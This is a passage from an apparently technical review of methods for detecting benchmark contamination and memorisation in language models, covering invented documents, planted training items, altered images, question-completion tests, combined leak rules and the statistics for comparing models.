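Unfamiliar names could explain the result for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct but not for Qwen, whose score fell as much when every name was real as when none were. Qwen's drop may have come from numbers that contradicted its training data, or from the new numbers themselves.

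If familiarity with the real names helps, the fall might be larger for names that appear more often in training data. Tighidet and colleagues counted the names in OLMo-3-7B-Think's training data and found no clear relationship with the size of the fall (correlation −0.10, interval −0.25 to 0.03). This is weak evidence that familiarity doesn't help, because all the texts are about famous subjects and the count is an average over all the names in a document. The gap also barely changed when they added randomness to two models' answers.

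None of these tests separates the effect of strange names from the effect of unknown ones. A tester could do this by filling the same templates with ordinary names for people who don't exist, such as a head of state called Peter Hollis. If accuracy recovered, the strangeness of the names would have caused the earlier drop.

Gu and colleagues came closer to this in the question-answering part of their study. They used more ordinary names, such as "Caleb Ardent" for the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and "Metrovale" for Toronto. They shifted all dates by 39 years and left other numbers alone. Without documents, the six models had an average F1 of about 20 out of 100 on the real questions and nearly zero on the invented ones, so the new names hid the answers. But when the models received ten documents, including all the ones they needed, they did at least as well with the invented names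 as with the real ones. Gu and colleagues think that knowledge about the real names sometimes distracted the models.

A gap between the real and invented versions did appear when the models had to search for the documents themselves, largely because the search program found fewer of the right documents in the invented version. Researchers who test search and reading together could mistake this for a difference in reading.

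Strange names might explain why Tighidet and colleagues found a fall in reading and Gu and colleagues didn't, but so might the original texts. Gu and colleagues had a language model write the invented documents first and then put in the real names, so neither version had appeared in training data. The originals in *MemoReason* are mostly Wikipedia passages that the models had probably seen many times, so editing them changes familiar wording as well as familiar facts.

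### Wikipedia passages that drift from the training text

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, studied familiar wording using real edits rather than invented details. They collected human-edited versions of the passages in six benchmarks, including SQuAD and HotpotQA, from Wikipedia's article histories. They tested eight small open models whose training data is public, and removed questions that a model could answer without the passage. For each edited passage, they measured how similar its meaning was to the text of the same article in the model's training data, then grouped the passages by similarity.

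Accuracy generally fell as the passages became less similar to the training text. The steepest drop was on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, where OLMo 2 7B's accuracy fell from 71.1% for the most similar passages to 12.5% for the least similar. The decline was much less steep on HotpotQA. Accuracy still declined when the models were asked to reason step by step. People who answered a sample of the same questions showed no consistent decline, so the edits probably hadn't made the questions unanswerable.

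The model's score of 12.5% on yes/no questions is far below the 50% expected from guessing because of how questions were removed. Wu and colleagues dropped the BoolQ items that this model could answer without the passage, about 49% of them, so its answer without the passage was wrong on every item that remained. If it ignored an unfamiliar passage and repeated those answers, it would score zero. It could also have replied "unanswerable", which the prompt allowed. The figure may rest on very few questions too, since 12.5% is one in eight.

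The trend across benchmarks is more convincing than this one number, but it is still a correlation. A passage that differs greatly from every version in the training data has usually been heavily edited, and may be shorter or worse organised. The human results are evidence that these differences don't explain the whole trend, although people may cope with bad writing better than a 7-billion-parameter model does.

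The names in these passages are real, so strange names can't have caused the decline. Recall of the answer is also an unlikely cause, because Wu and colleagues removed the questions each model could answer without the passage. The remaining explanation is close to the broader hypothesis that Tighidet and colleagues call memorization bias, in which a model takes its answer from the text but reads familiar text better. Such a model would score lower on a fictitious document even if it hadn't answered the original from memory.

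## Checking the tests on models with known training data

OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4o's training data, so nobody outside the company can check whether a test is right when it labels one of the model's answers as memorised. Researchers therefore can't count how often the tests are wrong on commercial models. They can if they train a model themselves, adding a random selection of test items to the training data and leaving out the rest, as Magar and Schwartz did with BERT. The table shows made-up results for a test on 200 items.

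| | Test flags the item | Test doesn't flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted in training | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Left out | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The test misses 40% of the planted items (the missed-case rate) and wrongly flags 10% of the left-out items (the false-alarm rate).

When leaked items are rare, a false-alarm rate of 10% can make most of this test's flags wrong. For example, if 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items had leaked, the test would correctly flag 30 of them and wrongly flag 95 of the other 950, so only 24% of its flags would be right.

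Knowing which items were planted in the training data also doesn't fully establish which ones a model memorised. A model can be trained on an item once and retain nothing, in which case a test is right not to flag it. It can also have learned the facts behind a left-out item from Wikipedia. Most of these studies therefore compare accuracy on planted and unplanted material to see whether the exposure made a difference.

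### Test items planted in Hubble

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of models on the same web text, but added planted material to the training data of only one model in each pair. The main models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The planted material included items from MMLU, HellaSwag, PopQA (questions about facts), PIQA (everyday physics) and WinoGrande (working out what a sentence refers to). Each item was inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with the number chosen at random. All the planted material, including book passages and biographies, made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set.

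In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. The same number of copies had less effect in the models trained on 500 billion tokens. Accuracy on the left-out items mostly didn't improve, so the models had learned particular items rather than the task.

WinoGrande items come in pairs, so each has a ready-made edit that changes the answer. A typical pair would be "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ was too large" and the same sentence with "small". The answer is "trophy" in the first and "suitcase" in the second. Wei and colleagues added only one sentence from each pair to the training data, then tested the models on the other. The models did worse on these sentences than on items whose paired sentence had not been added.

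This is good evidence that answer-changing edits can detect a leaked item. A model that got no benefit from the leak on the twins would have done as well on them as on other new items. These models did worse, presumably because the planted answer is wrong for the twin. The comparison with new items also makes it unlikely that the twins were simply harder, whereas difficulty is often a plausible explanation when testers edit questions for a commercial model.

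A leaked benchmark can also lower a model's score if the leak and the test use different formats. Wei and colleagues planted some WinoGrande items as completed sentences and others as multiple-choice questions. When tested on these items in the other format, the models did worse than on items they had never seen. For items planted as multiple choice and tested as sentences, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. If a tester's rewording also changes the format, accuracy could therefore fall sharply for reasons that have little to do with the new words.

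For MMLU, Wei and colleagues trained further models on paraphrases of the questions instead of exact copies. These models scored no better than chance on the original questions. They may have been too weak to connect two versions of a question, since models trained on 100 billion tokens score only 25% to 28% on MMLU even without the leak. This could explain why the result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that models trained on reworded test questions can match GPT-4.

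Paraphrasing the training text reduced recall of facts much less. Wei and colleagues also planted biographies of invented people. When they gave the larger model all but one of a person's details and asked it to pick the missing one, it was right every time after training on exact copies and 89% of the time after training on paraphrases. Given only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies in some formats. So, as argued earlier, a rewording test is likely to miss a fact that the model learned from several sources.

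Wei and colleagues didn't use rewordings or edits to label individual items, so their results don't include a false-alarm or missed-case rate. Anyone could measure these rates, because the models and the number of copies of each item are public.

### Contaminated mathematics evaluations

Most planted items have short answers or a few options to choose from. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, 2026) planted the MATH test set, which requires the model to write out a solution. They trained separate models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text that included 0 to 3,162 copies of all 5,000 problems with their solutions.

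With up to about 10 copies, the models scored barely higher than with none, but at around 100 copies their scores jumped to near the maximum. Schaeffer and colleagues then reworded the problems or changed their numbers. In the results they report for these tests, which go up to 316 copies, no model solved more than two problems out of 5,000 (0.04%).

Both kinds of edit appeared to detect almost every memorised solution, but these models made detection unusually easy. Without the leak they could solve almost none of the problems, so they couldn't work out the answer when the question changed. A capable model could memorise a problem and still solve the reworded version, and the test would miss the memorisation. The experiment also doesn't measure false alarms, because a model that can't solve the original problems has no correct answers that an edit could turn into wrong ones.

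The training text also contained a very large amount of test data. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text and about 20% of the smallest model's.

Schaeffer and colleagues also made the models' output more random by raising the temperature from 0 to 1. This cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for those with 10 copies or fewer. Accuracy fell most on long solutions. With 316 copies planted, the largest model lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of about 400. A model reciting a long solution has many chances to go wrong, whereas a short answer such as "pygmy chimpanzee" takes only a few tokens. Memorised answers in a benchmark like HotpotQA are therefore probably harder to disrupt than these results suggest.

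### Altered pictures

None of the planted items described so far came with a long document. The nearest equivalent is a study of models that answer questions about pictures, where the picture contains the information needed to answer. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) contaminated two such models, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, by fine-tuning them for one to three passes over benchmark items.

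To alter an item, Park and colleagues first picked a different option as the correct answer. GPT-4o then described a picture in which that answer would be right, and an image generator redrew the original to match, keeping the layout. In one example, the question asks for the speed limit on a road, and the new picture has a different number on the sign. An altered picture is the visual version of a counterfactual document. They discarded pictures that didn't clearly support the new answer, which left 440 of 765 items in RealWorldQA and about a third of the 1,500 in MMStar.

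They also used NaturalBench, which has pairs of real photographs with different answers to the same question. They trained on one photograph of each pair and tested on the other. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the clean models and for the same models after three passes of ordinary fine-tuning on the test items.

| Benchmark and model | Original | Altered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar, clean LLaVA | 37.8 | 69.3 | +31.5 |
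| MMStar, contaminated LLaVA | 50.7 | 37.0 | −13.7 |
| MMStar, clean Qwen2-VL | 62.0 | 78.2 | +16.2 |
| MMStar, contaminated Qwen2-VL | 99.0 | 56.0 | −43.0 |
| NaturalBench, clean LLaVA | 65.6 | 65.9 | +0.3 |
| NaturalBench, contaminated LLaVA | 98.6 | 53.1 | −45.6 |

Park and colleagues call a model contaminated if its accuracy falls on the altered items. On MMStar, this rule correctly classified all 12 contaminated versions and both clean models. Two clean models are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and the 12 contaminated versions are snapshots from only four training runs.

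The rule also depends on how hard the new pictures are. The clean models gained 16 and 32 points on MMStar, so the altered items were easier. Easier items make false alarms less likely for clean models, but they could hide contamination that adds only a few points. NaturalBench is a fairer comparison because the clean model did equally well on both sets of photographs.

A weaker leak produced a much less convincing result. When Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA into a large training set and trained LLaVA on it for one pass, the model's accuracy was 51.8% on the original pictures and 50.0% on the altered ones. They count this as a detection, but the difference is 8 pictures out of 440, which could easily be chance. The leak hadn't raised the model's score on the originals, where the clean model got 52.1%. The clean model improved by 4.3 points on the altered pictures, so the leak may have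 had some effect, but a tester without a clean model for comparison wouldn't know that.

Park and colleagues also contaminated LLaVA with questions that GPT-4o had paraphrased to share as few phrases as possible with the originals. After three passes of ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 63.6% on the original RealWorldQA questions and 49.8% with altered pictures. On MMStar, the smallest fall in the paraphrase trials was only about 1 point. Altering the pictures still revealed the leak, but rewording the questions might not have, because training on one wording had improved the models' scores on another. The models may also have recognised the original pictures, which they had seen in training, rather than the words.

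Park and colleagues also tried a version of context removal, comparing how well contaminated and clean models answered without the picture. They expected the contaminated models to do better. This was usually the case, but the contaminated LLaVA in the table scored 8.7% on MMStar without the picture, while the clean one scored 19.4%. Anyone judging by these scores would have missed the contamination, even though the model had trained on every item three times. Such a low score suggests that the model often failed to choose an option at all. It may also have needed the picture to recall the answer, just as a model might need the paragraphs to recall a leaked HotpotQA item.

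### Finishing a truncated question

Another test gives the model only the first part of the question, as plain text, and checks whether it produces the rest. For the Lomako item, the tester could stop just before the reserve's French name. A model that then writes "Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala" has almost certainly seen the question before, because nothing in the first part points to that reserve.

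This test became prominent through a puzzling result with Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba. Researchers had found that even training with random rewards improved its scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, while Llama's scores barely changed. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the problems had leaked into Qwen2.5's training data. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue the text.

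| Model and benchmark | Completes the question exactly | Gives the right answer anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B on LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

In one case, Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model correctly completed the question, which is about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, then solved it and got 7. The version of LiveMathBench they used was newer than the models, so its problems couldn't have leaked into the training data. The gap between Qwen2.5's results on MATH-500 and LiveMathBench makes it very likely that it had trained on MATH-500.

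The rest of a question can also be predictable without any leak. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often this causes false alarms by running the test on seven open models with 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models, so they supply known negatives without any planting. (Three of the models could have seen the 2025 problems.)

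With 40% or 60% of each problem given, no model completed any of the 60 problems exactly. With 80% given, 8.6% of completions were exact, and 6.2% were still exact on the 2026 problems alone. AIME problems often end with a phrase like "Find m+n", which may be all that's left in the last 20%. A looser rule accepts a completion that shares most of its words, in the same order, with the real ending. Its false alarm rate was 2.1% with 60% of the problem given and 13.1% with 80%.

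Anand reports a false-alarm rate of zero for exact matches at 40% and 60%, with an upper limit of 0.9%. That limit assumes that testing seven models on 60 problems gives 420 independent trials. If some problems have endings that every model can predict, the effective number of trials is closer to 60 and the limit is nearer 5%. Even at 5%, false alarms could explain very little of Qwen2.5-Math's 54.6%.

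The looser rule is much less reliable on MATH-500, where many problems are short. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was given 60% of each problem, the rule flagged 31.5% of the problems with at most eight words left, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25 left. Anand also checked whether models from other families completed the same problems. Counting only the flagged problems that those models mostly couldn't complete lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6% to 11.4%. The remaining rate was consistently higher for the two Qwen2.5 models than for the other five, so the test detects something specific to that family.

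Missed cases are harder to measure because most of these models have secret training data. Anand's main evidence comes from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The original model completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly, and the fine-tuned one completed 2.6%. The fine-tuned model may still benefit from the leak even though it rarely recites the questions, but Anand says this isn't proven.

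Fine-tuning could also just make a model worse at continuing plain text. Consistent with this, the base Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of the problems exactly in Wu and colleagues' study, while the chat version completed 8.8% in Anand's. Commercial chatbots have all been extensively fine-tuned, so their failure to complete a question is weak evidence that they never saw it.

### Finding questions that the model could not have memorised

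Known training data can also help identify clean items in an existing benchmark. In *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?*, Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two versions of BART, an older and fairly small language model. They trained both versions on the same collection of question-answering datasets, and trained one of them on two additional artificial datasets that teach simple numerical reasoning. The extra training improved scores on DROP and ROPES, two benchmarks that require reasoning over a passage, and Hartill and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had simply memorised similar questions.

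They compared every test item e with every training item t by converting the text into vectors and calculating

similarity = 100 × [cos(e_q, t_q) + cos(e_a, t_a)] / 2

Here q is the question with its passage, a is the answer, and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Identical items score 100. The method finds resemblances that a search for copied phrases would miss. For example, one test question asks which football team went scoreless in the third quarter, and a training question asks who had the lowest number of field goal yards. The answer to both is "Vikings", and the pair scores 90. A model could answer the test question because it resembles the training question.

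Hartill and colleagues kept only test items that scored below 60 against every training item and whose answer shared no words with that of the closest one. They chose 60 by reading the most similar pairs at different thresholds. This left 652 of 3,277 DROP questions and 197 of 1,688 ROPES questions. (They had already removed DROP questions with numeric answers, because so many answers are small numbers like 2 or 3.)

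On these questions, the extra training raised F1 from 41.7 to 45.5 on DROP (up 9.0%) and from 41.9 to 52.6 on ROPES (up 25.7%). Scores on the benchmarks that don't need this kind of reasoning didn't change significantly. So the model probably learned something general about reasoning over a passage.

The search covered only the fine-tuning data, and BART's original training could have included the Wikipedia passages behind some of the questions. Both versions started from the same BART, so this doesn't by itself explain the difference between them. It would matter more if the aim were to show that a model had no memory of the answer at all.

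The same filter could supply clean questions for measuring false alarms on any model with public training data. But the filter selects unusual questions by design, so a test might behave differently on them than on the rest of the benchmark.

### Small planted models and frontier models

Frontier models are far larger than the models in these experiments, which should make them memorise more. They also train on far more text, which should make them forget more. Hubble's largest training run used 500 billion tokens, while Llama 3, already an old model, trained on about 15 trillion.

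In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) planted questions from seven benchmarks in models' training data and measured the effect on accuracy. With 7 billion training tokens, four copies of each question raised accuracy by 5 points in a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 points in one with 1.6 billion. But when they trained the smaller model on about 37 billion tokens, even 12 copies had no detectable effect.

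Bordt and colleagues found similar forgetting in OLMo-7B. They inserted four copies of several benchmarks partway through its training, which raised accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. From the training settings, they estimate that Llama 3 405B has forgotten the data from the start of its training. Leaks could still affect such a model, because a popular benchmark can appear throughout the training data, and they found that examples repeated throughout training had the strongest effect.

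A model may retain leaked test items even when its scores no longer show an advantage. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) gave models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters 25 billion tokens of additional training, and inserted five copies of GSM8K and of MBPP, a set of programming problems, near the start. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both on other problems of the same kind, with no test items included, and the contaminated models again scored higher, typically by 2 to 4 points.

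A gap of that size on one benchmark is close to the margin of error, so the main evidence is that it appeared in nearly every model. The gap also slightly weakens Hartill and colleagues' control, since extra fine-tuning might have drawn out something BART had already learned.

The type of later training affects whether a perturbation test would detect the leak. After fine-tuning on worked solutions, the contaminated models had a bigger advantage on GSM8K but not on GSMPlus, which consists of edited GSM8K problems, so comparing scores on the two would reveal the leak. After reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, some of the advantage carried over to the edited problems, so the same comparison would understate the advantage.

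Schaeffer and colleagues, by contrast, used much smaller models and found that fine-tuning on MATH's training problems made heavily contaminated models worse at predicting the planted solutions, apparently because the models forgot them. The dose and the model size probably both matter, and neither study comes close to a frontier model in either respect.

Reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training frontier models, can make contamination harder for the tests to detect. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that methods which had detected known contamination did markedly worse after a short stage of reinforcement learning, while the inflated scores largely remained.

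## Combining the tests into a verdict

Fang and colleagues combine three of these tests into a single yes-or-no label. Their algorithm marks an item as leaked if the model does any of the following:

- gives the reference answer without the document, L(q) = a*
- misses the reference answer after an equivalent rewording, L(q̃, C) ≠ a*
- still gives the old answer to the contradictory question, L(q_con, C) = a*

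Applying the rule with DeepSeek-R1 marked 81% of 2WikiMQA items for rewriting, 77% of MultiFieldQA, 71% of HotpotQA and 61% of MuSiQue.

A rule like this accumulates the false alarms of all its tests. Suppose each test wrongly flags 10% of clean items, independently of the others. A clean item passes all three with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so the rule flags 27% of clean items. The table compares this with stricter rules, assuming each test also detects 60% of memorised items, like the made-up test in the previous section.

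| Items flagged by | Clean items flagged | Memorised items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three tests | 27% | 94% |
| At least two | 3% | 65% |
| All three | 0.1% | 22% |

Real tests probably aren't independent. The "any" rule would flag 10% of clean items if all three tests wrongly flagged the same ones, and 30% if no two tests wrongly flagged the same item.

Requiring two tests to agree would miss some memorised answers, because the tests detect different things. For example, only the closed-book test would flag a model that learned the bonobo's old name from Wikipedia.

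### Hard questions that count as leaked

Unlike the rule in the paper's text, the algorithm counts a failed rewording even if the model also missed the original question, so it can flag questions that are too hard for the model. Fang and colleagues don't give DeepSeek-R1's results on each test, but DeepSeek-V3's results on HotpotQA show how much this could matter. DeepSeek-V3 missed 38% of the reworded questions, and the algorithm would flag all of them. DeepSeek-V3 also missed 29% of the original questions. If it missed those again after rewording, the rule in the text would flag only the other 9%.

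DeepSeek-V3 also answered 39% of the questions without the documents and gave the old answer to 13% of the contradictory ones. If the three outcomes were independent, the algorithm would flag 1 − (0.61 × 0.62 × 0.87), or 67% of the items. That is close to the 71% for DeepSeek-R1, so a share this high could include many items that were just difficult.

The repair step also makes little sense for these items, because it keeps searching for evidence until the model correctly answers the reworded question, which the model has already failed to do. In the instructions published with their code, Fang and colleagues run the closed-book and question tests as separate scripts, so the instructions don't show which version of the rule produced the flagged shares.

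### Tests that rank the models differently

The three tests do not seem to measure the same thing, because a model that looks bad on one can look better on another. On 2WikiMQA, Phi-4 ties with GPT-4o for the highest closed-book accuracy (35%), yet its score rose by 17 points after rewording. Qwen3-8B ranks only seventh of nine closed-book (27%), but its score fell the most after rewording, by 33 points.

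HotpotQA is the only dataset with results for all three tests. The table shows how closely they agree across models.

| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Closed-book accuracy and fall after rewording (9 models) | 0.18 |
| Closed-book accuracy and rate of old answers (8 models) | −0.33 |
| Fall after rewording and rate of old answers (8 models) | −0.81 |

The last correlation is strong even for eight models, but it has the wrong sign. The models that lost the most after rewording were the least likely to repeat the old answer. Lenient grading of Phi-4 and Claude 3 Haiku doesn't explain this, since the correlation is still −0.73 without those two models.

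A possible explanation is that models differ in how much their answers depend on the wording of the question. A very sensitive model often changes its answer, which hurts it when the answer should stay the same and helps it when the answer should change. The reverse is true of an insensitive model. The two tests would then partly measure the same trait in opposite directions, and the "any" rule would flag both kinds of model.

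So "leaked" means only that DeepSeek-R1 could answer the item without the document, failed a reworded version of it, or repeated an old answer. Rewriting the document makes sense if the model already knows the answer. If the model failed because the rewording was faulty, the item needs a better rewording, and if the question was too hard, it needs no repair. Publishing the three results separately would let other researchers choose the right response.

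### Filtering out questions in advance

Some benchmark designers use only the closed-book test and delete the questions that fail it. In *RECON*, Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi (2026) generated 1,604 questions about 24 invented criminal, medical and financial case files. They asked GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each question without the case file, and removed the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two of the three models answered correctly.

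The models can't have memorised facts about invented cases, so the filter must mostly have removed questions that were easy to guess. Luck explains only some of these removals. If three models picked at random among six options, two or more would be right 7.4% of the time, or on about 29 of the 392 questions with six options and one right answer. Most of the other formats, such as putting events in order, are harder to get right by chance. So many of the 190 questions probably gave away the answer in their wording or options.

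A filter like this also lowers the closed-book scores of the models used for the filtering. Suppose three models guess at random on four-option questions and each scores 25%. Removing every question that at least two of them got right lowers each model's score to 16.7%, although a fourth model guessing at random on the remaining questions would still score 25%.

Moharir and colleagues report a closed-book accuracy of 5.7% on the remaining questions, but warn that it is biased downwards because the set consists of questions these models mostly failed. The best ordinary system scored 22.4% with the case files, and the downward bias makes the benefit of having the files look somewhat larger than it is. The filter may also slightly lower the three models' scores with the files, compared with other models, because it removed questions that suited those three.

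### Separating baseline ability from long-context ability

Another approach adjusts the score instead of the questions. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, wanted to know how well models handle long documents, regardless of how good they are at the task in general. They average a model's scores on texts of about 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens to get its base ability, then calculate a LongScore for each longer length l:

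LongScore(l) = (score at length l − base ability) / base ability

A LongScore of −20% means that the model loses a fifth of its short-text performance on long texts. Ranking models by LongScore instead of average long-text score changes their order. Of four models, Qwen2.5-14B had the best average score on long texts (40.7) but the worst LongScore (−31.1%), because its short-text score was 59.1. Llama 3.1 8B moved from third to first, with a short-text score of 44.0 and a LongScore of −17.4%.

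LongScore measures base ability by performance on short documents rather than closed-book accuracy, so it doesn't remove the effect of memory and can even give a higher score to a model that has memorised more answers. Suppose that two models read equally well at every length. Each can answer a third of the questions it doesn't already know when the text is short, and none when it is long. One knows 40% of the answers in advance, so it scores 60% on short texts and 40% on long ones, for a LongScore of −33%. The other knows none, so it scores 33% on short texts and zero on long ones, for a LongScore of −100%.

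For this reason the benchmark also has a closed-book filter, which excludes a question if the model's score without the context is above a threshold. LongScore also becomes unstable when base ability is low, as the paper acknowledges. For example, a model that goes from 4% to 6% has a LongScore of +50%.

### Crossing the document with the question

A more informative approach is to test the same model on every combination of four document conditions and three question versions, which takes twelve runs per item. The model gets the real document, no document, one from another item, or an invented one. The question is the original, a rewording with the same meaning, or a version changed so that its answer is different. When the document is invented, the names in all three questions are changed to match it.

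Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022) had used a similar range of documents in *DisentQA*. They trained T5 to give two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from memory, and tested it on the same 1,365 questions with the original passage, a counterfactual passage, a random passage and no passage. Removing the passage and replacing it with a random one are different tests, because models trained without counterfactual passages always recognised that a question was unanswerable when the passage was missing, but only 28% to 36% of the time when it was random.

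The model's answer from memory could also change with the passage. Asked who "the guy on Keeping Up with the Kardashians" is, the model gave Scott Disick from memory when the passage named Jonathan Cheban, but Kanye West when the passage named Jason Momoa. A model may therefore recall a different answer without a passage than it would with one.

The next table shows what four simple kinds of model would do. All four answer the original question correctly when given the real document. "Wrong" includes refusals.

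| What the model does | No document or swapped | Real, reworded question | Real, changed question | Invented, original question | Invented, changed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully, doesn't know the facts | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Recalls the facts, never reads | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Recites the benchmark item | Right | Wrong | Old answer | Wrong | Wrong |
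| Reads carelessly, doesn't know the facts | Wrong | Right | Old answer | Right | Old answer |

For the careless reader, the old answer in the last column is the invented one, such as "dwarf tassin". A model that is just sensitive to wording would fail reworded questions whether the documents are real or invented.

Some different models would still get the same results. A model that picks out the only animal in the text would match one that reads carefully, because the invented document also mentions only one animal. A model that has memorised the facts but always answers from the text could be right in every column, and so could one that answers from memory when the subject is familiar and from the text otherwise. Tell­ing those two apart also requires a counterfactual document.

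### A worked example with 200 items

Suppose a tester runs one model on 200 items, with five questions on each of 40 documents. The table gives invented numbers of correct answers.

| Document | Original question | Reworded question | Changed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 150 | 138 | 120 |
| None | 70 | 66 | 52 |
| Swapped | 46 | 43 | 34 |
| Invented | 132 | 122 | 104 |

Without a document, the model answers 70 of the original questions. It also does fairly well on the reworded and changed ones, so it seems to know the facts and not just the benchmark's questions. The lower scores with a swapped document suggest that irrelevant text keeps it from using some of this knowledge.

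Rewording the questions reduces the number of right answers by 12 with the real document and by 10 with the invented one, so memory of the original wording accounts for only about two of the 12.

Suppose the model also gives the old answer to 30 of the changed questions with the real document. For the 120 items it originally answered correctly with each document, it gives the old answer to 24 of the changed questions with the real document and 20 with the invented one. Careless reading would then explain most of these old answers.

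The remaining difference is that the score on the original questions falls from 150 to 132 when the document is invented. A model that recalls about 26% of the real answers without reading could produce this fall, according to the formula in the section on invented documents. A model that always reads but does better on familiar subjects could also produce it.

Fang and colleagues' algorithm would label far more of these items as leaked. It would flag 70 for closed-book answers, 62 for failed rewordings and 30 for old answers. If the three results were independent, some items would be flagged more than once, and the total would be about 124 items, or 62%.

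### Testing the difference

Before explaining the fall of 18, the tester should check that it isn't chance. Because both runs use matching questions, McNemar's test applies. Suppose that the model is right only with the real document on b = 30 items and only with the invented one on c = 12. Then

χ² = (30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 7.7

which is well above the 3.84 needed for significance. With small counts, an exact version is safer. As *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, explains, if neither condition is better, each of the 42 items that changed is like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would happen about 0.8% of the time.

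Tighidet and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B-Think got 17% of the invented versions wrong among questions it had answered correctly in the original, and 11% of the originals wrong among questions it had answered correctly in the invented version. A large gap can be due to chance when the sample is small. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) found that a 14.3-point gap between two models on incomplete contexts was not statistically significant.

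McNemar's test also treats the 200 items as independent, although each document has five questions. If there are m questions per document and results within a document have correlation ρ, the variance grows by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In *RECON*, Moharir and colleagues had about 59 questions per case and estimated ρ at 0.07. This gives a design effect of 5.1, so their 1,414 questions carried about as much information as 280 independent ones.

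With five questions per document and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 2.2. The 9-percentage-point fall in the worked example has a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 15 points if the items are treated as independent. Accounting for shared documents widens the interval to about 0 to 18 points, which makes the result borderline.

The tester can get this interval by bootstrapping whole documents, keeping each document's five questions together, as Tighidet and colleagues did. The same procedure can compare the two rewording falls, which McNemar's test can't do because the comparison involves four runs per item. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) similarly recommends paired differences, and standard errors that account for related groups of questions, such as those in SQuAD and DROP.

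More documents would help more than extra questions on the same ones, but they take a lot of work to make. Each template by Tighidet and colleagues took about two hours of human work, even with an AI system writing the first drafts. At that rate, 40 templates would take about 80 hours.

### Claims about an item, a benchmark or a model

The pattern of results for a single item is weak evidence, because models make random mistakes. If a careful reader has an 80% chance of being right in each of the six runs with a real or invented document, it will get all six right on only 0.8⁶ = 26% of items. About three quarters of its items will therefore deviate from the pattern expected of a careful reader.

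Repeating the runs helps, because a model that gives a specific name without the document in nine out of ten attempts has almost certainly learned the answer in training or can infer it. To show that the benchmark item itself was in the training data, the tester needs other evidence, such as the model completing the question's exact wording.

A claim about a benchmark needs results from several models, and it can go out of date. The 71% for HotpotQA applies only to DeepSeek-R1 under one rule. The test would flag different items with another model, and a newer model may answer more of the questions without the documents. A designer can reasonably claim that particular models could answer a given share of the questions without the documents on a particular date.

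Claims that one model relies on memory more than another need the most care, because nine models give 36 pairs. If the models did not differ, a 5% threshold would still produce about two significant differences on average. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compares any number of models in one analysis that accounts for shared questions and groups of related questions. In a test with six models and 1,497 questions, the claims that one model was better than another held up only when the analysis both paired results by question and corrected for multiple comparisons.

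The drop in accuracy on invented documents isn't enough to rank models either. In Tighidet and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 8B had one of the smallest overall drops but ranked seventh of nine in accuracy on the invented documents. A model can have a small drop because it reads unfamiliar text well or because it does poorly on both versions, so reports should give both accuracies as well as the difference.
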